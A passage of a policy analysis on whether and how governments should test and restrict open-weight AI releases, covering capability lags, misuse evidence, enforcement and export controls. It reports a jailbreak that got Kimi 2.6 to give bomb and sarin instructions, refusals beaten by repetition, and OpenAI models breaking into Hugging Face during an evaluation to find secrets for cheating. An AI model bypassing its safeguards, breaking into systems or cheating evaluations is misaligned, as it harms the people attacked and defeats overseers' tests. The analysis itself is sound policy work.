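The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, mostly takes the second approach, because its exception for publicly accessible information doesn't apply when the source is another foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). Each of the five releases in the example would therefore count for the full 12 units, and the availability of the others wouldn't help it pass.

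The drawback is that the evaluator would still count 12 units of harm against the new release when an equivalent model is already public. Refusing the release would then prevent none of that harm, and people would lose the new model's benefits. An evaluator could avoid both mistakes by giving the authority two estimates, one for refusing this release alone and one for refusing every similar release the law covers.

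The exception also covers only information that a model outputs. It helps a developer whose model explains a well-known method of attack, but does little for one whose model carries out the attack.

### How soon an equivalent model appears

The research organisation Epoch AI compares models on an index of general capability. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3 months. In May 2026 it reported that the gap had averaged 4 months since January, about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

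In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which describes two kinds of test behind its estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released 4 months earlier. AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model released almost 7 months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

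In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which collects its work on the subject, put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The table's last column applies each lag to the invented model that causes 12 units of harm a year.

| Estimate | Capability | Lag in months | Harm averted by one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 | 3 |
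| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 | 4 |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 | 6 to 7 |

These figures don't show a clear trend. AISI found a shrinking gap in cyber capabilities, but Epoch's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range, and the two organisations use different tests. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI declined to predict whether open-weight models would match them as quickly.

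The last column also assumes that the refused model is as good as the best closed ones. Most open-weight models are some way behind those, and several developers have reached a similar level, so a replacement may arrive much sooner. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that it probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at the time. Moonshot had said it would release Kimi K3's weights at the end of July, and The Decoder reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 in a joint evaluation by the British and American institutes. Refusing GLM-5.2 alone would therefore have kept that level of capability from attackers for about two months at most, which would avert 2 units of harm in the example.

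Even a short delay can be useful. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar models without safeguards. The first months after a new capability appears may be the most dangerous, because defenders have fixed the fewest flaws. Developers can provide some of this time voluntarily. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights while it completed safety work. Such a delay helps only if no rival publishes an equivalent model first.

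### Evidence of misuse

The best-documented harm from open models involves sexual images, including images of children. According to Kapoor and colleagues, people used open models to make vast numbers of altered images of real people in the two years to early 2024. Yet the main 2026 proposals would do little about this harm, because an image generator that causes it could still pass their tests. Anthropic's framework does not include it among its four risks, and the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage.

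There is less evidence about language models. *Public Safety*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, notes that Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers obtain other people's login credentials. CBS News describes a more recent demonstration in which researchers at the security company Mindgard interfered with the instructions that govern the open-weight Kimi 2.6 and got the model to respond as if it were in a safe test environment. Over a week, it produced bomb-making instructions and a recipe for the nerve agent sarin. CBS News doesn't report whether the instructions would have worked. Similar tricks work on closed models, so the demonstration is better evidence of weak safeguards than of marginal risk.

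The small number of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because misuse of open-weight models is harder to detect. Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", which it discovered partly because it could monitor its own servers. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own hardware, their activity might never have been detected.

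Cyber evaluations give more direct evidence of what attackers could do. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so an attacker could read them, work out which flaws they repaired, and exploit those flaws on computers without the update. The model did this for six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim.

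Although this was a researchers' demonstration, it weakens the case for the low rating Kapoor and colleagues gave in 2024. They had found no evidence of malicious users succeeding at this kind of work, but an open-weight model can now do it at a price a small criminal group could pay. The marginal risk is less certain, because closed models may be able to do the same work, and it depends on how often their hosts would recognise and refuse these requests.

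Open-weight models offer much less resistance. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusals. In the joint evaluation, Kimi K3 helped develop exploits and carry out offensive operations without objecting, although it could not manage the hardest exploits and was far behind the leading American models.

Low prices can help attackers too. AISI calculated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus 4.5, although DeepSeek's model is less capable. AISI's networks have no active defenders and don't penalise a model for setting off alarms, so these results probably exaggerate how well the models would do against a well-protected company.

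### Evidence on biological weapons

Kapoor and colleagues cite two trials from early 2024 that tested whether language models help people plan biological attacks. In the first, Mouton and colleagues at the research organisation RAND asked small teams to role-play attackers and write a plan. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were.

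In the second trial, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI gave 100 people questions about the steps involved in making a biological threat. Half were biologists with doctorates and half were students. Those who could use GPT-4 and the internet gave slightly more accurate answers than those who could use only the internet, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Neither trial rules out a modest effect, because small samples can easily miss one. Both measured what people could write down, which may be very different from what they could do in a laboratory. The models they tested are also now far out of date. NTIA similarly concluded in 2024 that no existing model gave more help with such weapons than information already on the internet, but it warned that this could change as models got better at multi-step reasoning.

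Models have improved a great deal since then. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first matched experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and later exceeded the expert baseline by up to 60%. They can increasingly help someone during laboratory work, which matters more than answering written questions because it could make up for a novice's lack of practical experience. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and some manual skill, and NTIA noted that information may not be the greatest obstacle.

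Omitting dangerous knowledge from an open model may not keep it out for long. NTIA quotes a warning from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security about Evo, an open model trained on genetic data. Less than a month after its release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the outer shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The center argued that a developer's decision to leave a capability out is "far from final" once the weights are public. It did not allege that anyone had misused the fine-tuned model.

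### What people would lose

The July 2026 letter hosted by Microsoft compares open weights to open-source software, which supports most of the internet. It argues that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training their own models or paying top prices for every task. Customers can keep their data to themselves, adapt a model to their needs and avoid dependence on one supplier.

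AISI's evaluation supports the argument about cost. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. An insurer that processes thousands of letters a day would notice such a difference. AISI also confirms that users can depend on an open-weight model because its developer can't change or withdraw it.

A hospital or bank may care more about privacy than price, because the law may restrict where it sends its records. For these users, hosted access is a poor substitute for open weights, although a developer could give some of them the weights under contract.

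Researchers use open weights to study how models work internally and to repeat earlier experiments. Closed developers regularly retire old models, and outsiders can then no longer check results that depended on them. Kapoor and colleagues mention a team that needed a model without safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including their toxic comments. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". However, some research also requires training data, which many open-weight developers don't publish.

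The letter's argument about competition is more disputed. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, accepts that open models help researchers and protect private data but argues that they haven't broken up the industry's oligopolies. Atkinson used to be a lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes open models. Kapoor and colleagues also doubted that open weights would reduce concentration among chip suppliers. But Atkinson wrote before the release of Kimi K3, and the alarm that release caused among closed developers suggests that open-weight models now put pressure on closed developers' prices.

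The letter also claims that openness may make AI safer, because more people can examine a model and fix its weaknesses. The comparison with open-source software is weakest here. A programmer who finds a flaw in public code can often see what is wrong and write a correction. Nobody can read weights in the same way, and a corrected version doesn't replace the copies that attackers already have. Outside scrutiny is still valuable for the next model and for ordinary users who install the corrected version.

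Blocking the release of a model that failed a safety test would remove only some of these benefits, because people could still use every open-weight model that passed. A company that needed the blocked model's extra ability would have to use a weaker model, or pay for hosted access if it was available.

If an equivalent model soon appears, it will bring both the harm and the benefits that the refusal had prevented. Suppose that the hypothetical model would provide 9 units of benefit a year beyond what other models offer, and that testing, paperwork and appeals use up 2 units in total, however long the refusal lasts.

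| Time until an equivalent open model appears | Harm averted | Benefit lost | Fixed cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 8 months | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 months | 12 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| 36 months | 36 | 27 | 2 | 7 |

With these numbers, refusing one release is worthwhile only if it delays the capability by more than 8 months, which is longer than any of the 2026 estimates of the lag. A rule that covered enough developers to delay the capability by three years would be clearly worthwhile. But if the benefits were worth 15 units a year, refusal would do more harm than good no matter how long the delay. The critics' point about replacement models is therefore a good argument against isolated refusals, but it has little bearing on a rule that most developers have to follow.

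### The Hugging Face investigation

The letter argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had made a practical case for this a week earlier. It describes how the intruder in the July break-in got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder left a log of more than 17,000 events.

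Closed models refused to analyse the log because it contained large amounts of real attack code, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model helped reconstruct the sequence of events and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. Running it locally also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company.

OpenAI later explained that its models had broken in during an evaluation, looking for secret information that would help them cheat. Refusing to let developers publish open weights would not have prevented this attack and could have slowed the response.

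The case is good evidence that defenders can need a model they control, at least in an emergency. But Hugging Face needed help reading a log, which may not require a model that is dangerous in an attacker's hands. If GLM-5.2 had passed the safety test and only more capable models had failed, the investigation would not have been affected. Developers of closed models could also give vetted security teams a version with fewer restrictions. That would fix the refusals, but the sensitive data would still have to leave the company.

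Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. David Sacks drew the broader conclusion that there was "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also mentioned 15 critical security bugs that Kimi K3 had fixed after American models refused. That claim came from one developer who used the model, and nobody appears to have tested it systematically. Even if it is true, a model that accepts such requests would also help someone who wanted to exploit the bugs.

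### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Amodei doubts that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers, mainly because of the danger from weaponised viruses. In his July post for Anthropic, he cited Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, as evidence that even a very fast response to a pandemic takes a large effort and a long time. He accepted the letter's points about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition.

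To defend itself with a vaccine, a country has to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to millions of people, and an AI model can speed up only some of that work. Even if attackers and defenders got the same model on the same day, the attackers might be ready first.

The evidence on whether models help attackers is much less settled. The trials from 2024 found no clear benefit to attackers, while the later results on expert questions and laboratory support are worrying but indirect. Amodei's argument also depends on the materials being widely available. If companies that sell synthetic DNA screened every order carefully, a model's instructions would be less useful to an attacker. His concern justifies testing biological capabilities thoroughly before publication, but it doesn't show that current open-weight models give attackers such an advantage.

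The balance in cybersecurity is harder to judge, because attackers and defenders can both act quickly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a disagreement between Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, and Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI. Delangue believes a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

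They may both be right about different defenders. Hugging Face has skilled engineers and the hardware to run a large model, so it can benefit from open weights almost immediately. A hospital has to wait for its suppliers to fix their software and then install the updates without interrupting patient care. The Firefox result supports Papadatos, because the model attacked users who had not yet received a fix that already existed. Software companies could reduce the danger by delivering fixes sooner, whether or not the authority refused the release.

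### The charge of commercial interest

Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition". Axios describes the worry as regulatory capture, in which companies use safety rules to keep competitors out. The charge is plausible because customers who can download a good alternative have less reason to pay for a closed model.

Some of Anthropic's positions don't fit the charge well, including Amodei's opposition to a ban on Chinese models in American businesses. Anthropic also endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without those provisions. But supporting stricter rules doesn't prove that a company is disinterested, since a rich company can afford tests that might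 ruin a smaller one. Restricting distillation would also benefit Anthropic commercially, whether or not it improved security.

The letter's signatories have commercial interests too. Besides Nvidia's chip sales, The State of AI points to Microsoft's business of hosting both open and closed models. If a commercial motive were enough to refute an argument, it would refute both the letter and Anthropic's reply.

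A company's motive matters most when outsiders can't check its claims. If Anthropic reports that its hosted safeguards stop nearly every attack, an authority should ask someone else to test them. But journalists have removed an open-weight model's refusals with a free tool, so nobody has to take Anthropic's word that it can be done. The estimates of the cyber lag come from AISI, a government body, and Epoch AI, a research organisation. Sacks would need to show that this evidence is wrong, or that the proposed rule goes further than the evidence justifies. The second criticism is more promising, because companies can easily hide an advantage in the details of a threshold or a testing fee.

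### Official advice since 2024

In July 2024, NTIA advised the American government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to monitor their risks. In its report's chapter on public safety, NTIA found that the marginal risk was uncertain for both biological weapons and cyberattacks, and that open weights benefited defence, research and independent audits. The advice was reasonable given the models of the time, but it depended on evidence that NTIA expected to change.

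Official bodies have since become more worried without calling for a general ban. In July 2026 AISI wrote that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It also said that open weights have real benefits and that some of its own safety research depends on them. It recommended combining several protections, none of which guarantees safety, and repeated the National Cyber Security Centre's advice that organisations strengthen their basic defences.

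Governments now do much of the monitoring that NTIA recommended, but they often do it too late to influence a release. AISI planned to put Kimi K3 through the same tests as GLM-5.2 only after Moonshot had published the weights. Such results can prompt companies to fix their systems but can no longer keep the model from attackers.

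## Whom a ban could reach

An authority that bans a model has to direct the order at someone. It could forbid the developer to publish the weights, a platform such as Hugging Face to distribute them, a cloud company to host the model, a business to use it, or a private person to keep a copy. These orders would stop different things and burden different parties, though people tend to call any of them "banning the model".

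| Target | Can the authority find and punish them? | What the order would stop | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer publishing the weights | Easily, if the developer has staff or property in the country | The whole release if the order comes first; only later versions if it comes too late | The developer, and everyone who would have used the weights |
| Platform distributing them | Easily, if it does business in the country | Convenient downloads of the model and of altered copies | The platform, researchers and hobbyists |
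| Cloud company hosting the model | Easily, for the large companies | Use by people without suitable hardware | The company and its customers |
| Business using the model | Fairly easily, through audits, contracts and staff who report it | Legitimate use, and any accidents it would have caused | The business, which has to switch models |
| Person keeping a copy | Rarely, unless the police search the disk for another reason | Very little, apart from some deterrence | The few people the police catch, and anyone whose disk they search |

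A ban would affect two kinds of cloud service differently. When a cloud company runs the model itself and sells the answers, it knows which model it is running and can stop. When it rents out empty servers, customers load their own files, and the company normally doesn't look at them.

Punishment works best on people with something to lose. The insurer would delete a banned model as soon as its lawyers heard about the order, but someone planning a biological attack already risks a much worse penalty than a fine for keeping a file. Even so, BitDegree's *New US Bill Could Ban AI Trade with China* describes a bill proposed by Senator Josh Hawley that would effectively have stopped ordinary Americans from downloading the DeepSeek chatbot, with fines of up to $100 million.

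### An American model that nobody has published

Suppose an American company plans to publish a model's weights next month, but a test shows that the model gives real help with making pathogens once its refusals are removed. The authority knows who the developer is, and every copy is on machines that the developer controls or has authorised. One order is enough to stop the release before anyone downloads the model, provided the law allows it and nobody steals the files.

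A company could not easily avoid the order by moving abroad, because it would have to take the weights with it, and a government can treat that transfer as an export. In a comparable case, a Chinese security review led to the reversal of Meta's deal to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had already moved to Singapore, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

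An order to an American developer has no effect on its foreign competitors. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would lead governments, universities and start-ups elsewhere to build on Chinese models. CyberScoop reported that five Democratic senators gave a similar warning in August 2026 about the Trump administration's interventions, including its suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's closed models. These are serious objections to stopping American releases in general, but they are weaker against an order that stops one dangerous model and leaves the developer free to publish others.

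### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the full weights by 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Before Moonshot published the weights, an order to the company could have kept them private, but only the Chinese government could have enforced it. Now that people around the world have copies, even an order from Beijing could stop only future versions.

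American officials could still have the model removed from American platforms and forbid American companies to host or use it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* explains that this would be hard to enforce because businesses can run the weights on private infrastructure. An inspector would have to know what was on a company's own servers.

The large hosts are easier to control, partly because of Moonshot's terms. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, notes in Lawfare that Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the company. The US government could try to forbid those agreements, which would put pressure on the biggest hosts without requiring it to find individual users. Forbidding them would not affect people who run the model privately.

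A platform that removed a model would also have to decide what to do with its derivatives. Alibaba's Qwen family forms the base of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to the National Law Review. If a Qwen model failed a safety test, the platform would have to work out which of its thousands of variants were still dangerous, since further training might have removed the dangerous capability from some and strengthened it in others. Comparing files easily identifies exact copies but not fine-tuned variants, because even light fine-tuning changes the file.

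The costs to legitimate users could be large. The same article puts Chinese models at about 61% of the text processed in mid-2026 through OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between models. That figure probably overstates the Chinese share of the whole market, because OpenRouter's customers are likely more willing than most companies to try cheap new models. Even so, many businesses would have to change suppliers.

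Sharma compares these restrictions with earlier American action against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. A government can embargo radio equipment or order operators to remove it, but it can't do the same to weights. She adds that a true ban on downloads may not be lawful. She writes that every restriction Congress has enacted applies to the government's own purchasing, such as Pentagon systems and federal contracts. The government can enforce these rules because it is the customer, but they don't cover private use.

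### Attackers, businesses and contraband

Amodei objects to barring American businesses from using Chinese models because attackers are rarely legitimate businesses. This objection is right about deliberate attacks, since a ban that forces an insurer to stop using Kimi K3 won't stop a criminal group from using it.

In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei applied the same reasoning to serious alignment problems, in which a model behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. The reasoning doesn't work for these problems because they can cause harm without a bad actor. If a model tends to break into other systems while carrying out an ordinary task, the accident may happen at a law-abiding business. Forbidding businesses to use that model would reduce the danger roughly in proportion to how much work they had been giving it. Amodei's reasoning therefore applies to a model that failed testing because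 it could help attackers, but not to one that failed because it behaves unsafely.

Some officials also want restrictions for reasons unrelated to safety. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent's warning that "open source is not open season on American IP", and treats it as a trade argument about dumping (selling exports at artificially low prices). A ban on business use might serve that purpose well, but a safety test has no bearing on it.

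MacCarthy's proposed ban on models that fail testing faces a broader objection from the AI reporter Tony Peng. Peng argues that published weights are "shared globally in minutes", so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad downloaded the files. MacCarthy compares this argument to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He writes that governments ban guns, child sexual abuse material and copyright infringement even though some people break those laws.

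His general point is sound, since a law can be worthwhile even if some people evade it. But the three examples support it to different degrees. Someone has to manufacture each gun and carry it across a border, whereas a file costs almost nothing to copy. Copyright infringement involves files, but pirated films are still easy to find, so that example gives his point little support. Child sexual abuse material is the closest comparison, because platforms around the world cooperate in removing it and few people defend its distribution. But many companies and researchers would defend a useful open-weight model, and some governments might refuse to ban it.

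The comparison also depends on what the law is meant to prevent. A ban that removes 90% of guns may prevent many deaths, but if a ban removes 90% of a model's copies, people can still make unlimited new ones from the rest, and a single successful biological attack could be catastrophic.

MacCarthy claims more specifically that bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run the model on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that an American ban can reach those services. But bad actors don't always need those services. People can share weights through file-sharing networks, foreign websites or a disk in the post, and many models run on the user's own hardware.

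### How much hardware a user needs

How far attackers depend on cloud companies is largely a matter of memory. To run a model at a reasonable speed, a computer has to hold its weights in fast memory. The space needed is:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

People often compress weights to 4 bits each, which loses a little quality. The table uses that figure and a download speed of 100 megabits a second, a fairly ordinary home connection.

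| Parameters | Size of the weights | Download time | Hardware that can hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 15 GB | 20 minutes | A good gaming computer |
| 120 billion, about the size of the larger gpt-oss | 60 GB | 80 minutes | A well-equipped workstation |
| 2 trillion | 1,000 GB | 22 hours | A server with eight data-centre chips of 141 GB each |

Kimi K3 has at least 2 trillion parameters, so it belongs in the last row. Peng's "minutes" is too short for a home download but about right for a data centre with a connection 100 times faster, which would need 13 minutes. Once a few data centres have copies, the model cannot be recalled.

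MacCarthy's argument is strongest for these very large models, since few amateurs own an eight-chip server and most would need a host. But they could use a host in another country, or rent empty servers and load the weights themselves. To prevent such rentals, cloud companies would have to check what their customers run, and the insurer would lose some of the privacy that made an open-weight model attractive.

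An order to cloud companies would do almost nothing to restrict a model of 30 billion parameters. An order to platforms would make the file harder to find, but anyone who already had a copy could keep using it offline.

The most capable models now tend to be large, which supports MacCarthy's argument. This could change as developers learn to get the same ability from smaller models. Someone with the weights of a large model can also distil it into a smaller one, which might keep enough of the capability to be dangerous.

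How much harm is prevented by making a model harder to get depends on who the attackers are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 parties would misuse a model. Five are organised groups that would cause 80 units of harm between them, and 95 are amateurs who would cause 20 units between them. If taking the model off platforms and clouds makes 76 of the amateurs give up but none of the groups, it stops 76% of the attackers but only 16% of the harm, assuming each amateur would cause the same amount.

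The result reverses if most of the danger comes from amateurs. In biology, the main worry is that a model will help novices, and a novice who can't set up a server may well give up. A ransomware gang has technical staff and money, so it is more likely to persist. Removing a published model from platforms and clouds is therefore probably more useful against biological risks than against cyberattacks, although the people most determined to build a weapon would be the least likely to give up.

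### What export controls can do

An export control requires a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad, and can also cover giving technology to a foreigner inside the country. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can still work for open-weight models, but only "at the right chokepoints".

The obvious time to block the release of an American model is before its weights are published. Posting weights on a public website makes them available to every foreigner with an internet connection, so requiring an export licence to post them would amount to requiring a licence to publish. Without that licence, Americans couldn't get the weights either, unless the developer distributed them privately.

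That alternative would no longer be open release. An article in Just Security points out that export controls on open models would require developers to check who their customers are, which would destroy the core of open access, and that the controls would do little about domestic misuse. An American who passed the check could still remove the model's refusals, and a foreigner might get the weights from any American willing to share them.

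The United States briefly controlled the export of model weights but deliberately exempted published ones. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created export category 4E091 for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the category did not cover weights that count as "published" under American export law. The exemption depended partly on the terms of the model's copyright licence, so calling a model open was not enough to exempt it.

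The rule also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model, according to the National Law Review. Each larger open release would therefore raise the threshold. If a developer published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the control would no longer cover a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26, because an adversary would have little reason to steal it when a stronger one was free.

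Exempting published weights made sense for a control meant to protect secrets, but it made the control useless as a response to failed safety testing. A developer could escape the control by publishing the weights, which is what a safety authority might want to prevent. The Commerce Department had judged that, for the time being, the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence outweighed the risks. It did not make the exemption depend on how a model performed in testing.

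The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. ChinaTalk describes the control as rescinded, while Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the administration just isn't enforcing it. In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) quotes him as saying that a year earlier policymakers in Washington "were debating a ban on open weight models". The government returned to export controls in June 2026 with its directive to Anthropic, but the directive concerned closed models that ran on Anthropic's own servers and that the company could switch off.

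Chip controls may be the best way to reach foreign developers. Amodei argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and that restricting those chips would indirectly reduce misuse by making it harder to train models outside the reach of American law. ChinaTalk reports that the largest training runs behind released Chinese models used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the old American threshold, and that China remains short of computing power. Yet Kimi K3 was developed despite that shortage. Chip controls may delay later models, safe and dangerous alike, but they have no effect on weights that are already public. A July 2026 article in Lawfare also disputes the wider belief that denying rivals access to AI keeps the United States ahead.

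Congress has considered punishing foreign developers directly. *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a draft by Representative Bill Huizenga would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models through distillation, and to consider sanctioning them or adding them to the Commerce Department's blacklist. In August, a bipartisan group of senators introduced the BLADE Act, which *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026) describes as a deterrent to foreign actors who steal the capabilities of American models. Both proposals would punish developers for how they built a model, whether or not it is dangerous, so neither would reach a developer who built a dangerous model without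 distillation.

### China's controls on its own models

The Chinese government has the best chance of stopping a Chinese release, and by July 2026 its regulators were reportedly discussing export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* describes Beijing considering these limits while Washington wanted to restrict which Chinese models entered the United States.

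On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control list. The draft would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. Comments were due by 15 November, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, according to the National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026).

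One of the prohibited technologies is AI with powerful offensive cyber capabilities. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, lists the signs as high success rates in writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes (closed test environments) and self-replicating. The draft comes close to a conditional ban on releasing such models abroad, because the prohibition depends on what a model can do. None of the prohibited AI technologies that Colville describes concerns help with biological weapons.

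Other advanced models would need an export licence if they were trained with at least 10^26 operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's leading models. ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached the training threshold by 20 October, but that four, including Kimi K3, had passed the size threshold. It warns that developers could avoid the size limit by building slightly smaller models. The ranking condition is harder to avoid and to predict, since a model might qualify by reaching the top ten on a single measure, such as its number of users.

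The draft has different rules for hosted access and weights. Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through apps and online services without a licence. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that putting a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese company using its own foreign servers could qualify for an automatic licence. A developer could therefore still earn money from foreign users while the government decided what to do about the weights.

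It is unclear how strict the rules would be for open releases. The commerce ministry has promised automatic licences for open-source AI in the restricted category and says exports could proceed once the developer had registered them. Colville notes that an automatic licence for importing goods usually takes ten working days, but no such procedure exists yet for technology. He expects the government to monitor most releases without obstructing them, but thinks it has gained a way to delay or block them later.

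The draft controls would not cover technology that is already public through open release, according to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report of the ministry's remarks in the state newspaper Global Times. This exemption is realistic, but it gives developers a reason to publish before the final rules take effect. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam expects Indian businesses that rely on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba to face uncertainty, mainly over future releases.

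The ministry justifies the controls by warning that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could use AI to attack critical infrastructure, which is very close to Amodei's worry about misuse. The proposal also protects Chinese companies' technology from foreign competitors, and a licensing official could refuse a release for that reason while citing safety. Published test results would make it easier to judge whether safety was the real reason.

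### Why both sides want global testing

Amodei and MacCarthy disagree about how much an American ban could do once weights are public, but both conclude that testing has to include China. If only American developers face a test, people can download an equally dangerous model from elsewhere. If the Chinese government also stops its developers from publishing models that fail, both governments can intervene before the weights are public.

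Amodei and MacCarthy both think limited cooperation with China is possible. Amodei believes preventing AI-assisted biological weapons is in China's interest too. MacCarthy points to existing joint police work against online scam centres and child abuse networks, and recommends keeping the common aim "clear, narrow, and technical". He also wants to require any model sold in the United States to comply with American safety rules, which would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to cooperate.

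Restricting business use is easier to justify as pressure on developers than as a way to stop attackers. Sharma writes in Lawfare that Moonshot's revenue from its paid service has reportedly tripled since Kimi K3's release, so losing American customers might hurt the company. But the threat of losing them would encourage Moonshot to make its models safer only if it could regain the market by passing a test. If the United States banned Chinese models regardless of their results, Moonshot would no longer have that incentive.

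An agreement on open-weight models would be easier to check than one on military AI. Once a developer publishes weights, foreign evaluators can test them and see whether the model should have passed. They can't test a model that an army keeps secret, which is the danger Amodei fears most. Testing published weights comes too late to prevent their release, but it would show whether the other government was keeping its promise. To check before release, governments would have to let foreign evaluators examine unpublished models or trust test results from each other's laboratories.

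After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The incident channel could help if an AI agent from one country broke into systems in the other. It would not require either government to test a model before its developer published the weights, or to stop the release if the model failed.

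## Licences, bans and lighter rules

Under a licensing law, a developer may not publish a model until an authority gives permission, so the weights stay private if the authority does nothing. Under a liability law, the developer may publish at any time, and a court reviews the release only after someone suffers harm and sues. Most of the 2026 proposals fall between the two.

| Legal form | Who acts first | Who has to prove the case | If nobody acts | Example |
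|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before release | The developer applies | The developer, that the model is safe enough | The weights stay private | Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act |
| Review with a deadline | The developer submits the model | The reviewer, that something needs fixing | The developer may publish after the deadline | American AI Security Act |
| Ban after a failed test | An evaluator reports the failure | The authority, that the model failed | The developer may publish, unless the test has to come first | Anthropic's June framework |
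| Court order | An agency sues | The agency, to a judge | The developer may publish | Anthropic's autumn draft bill |
| Duty to notify and publish results | The developer reports | Nobody has to prove that the model is safe | The developer may publish | California's SB 53 |
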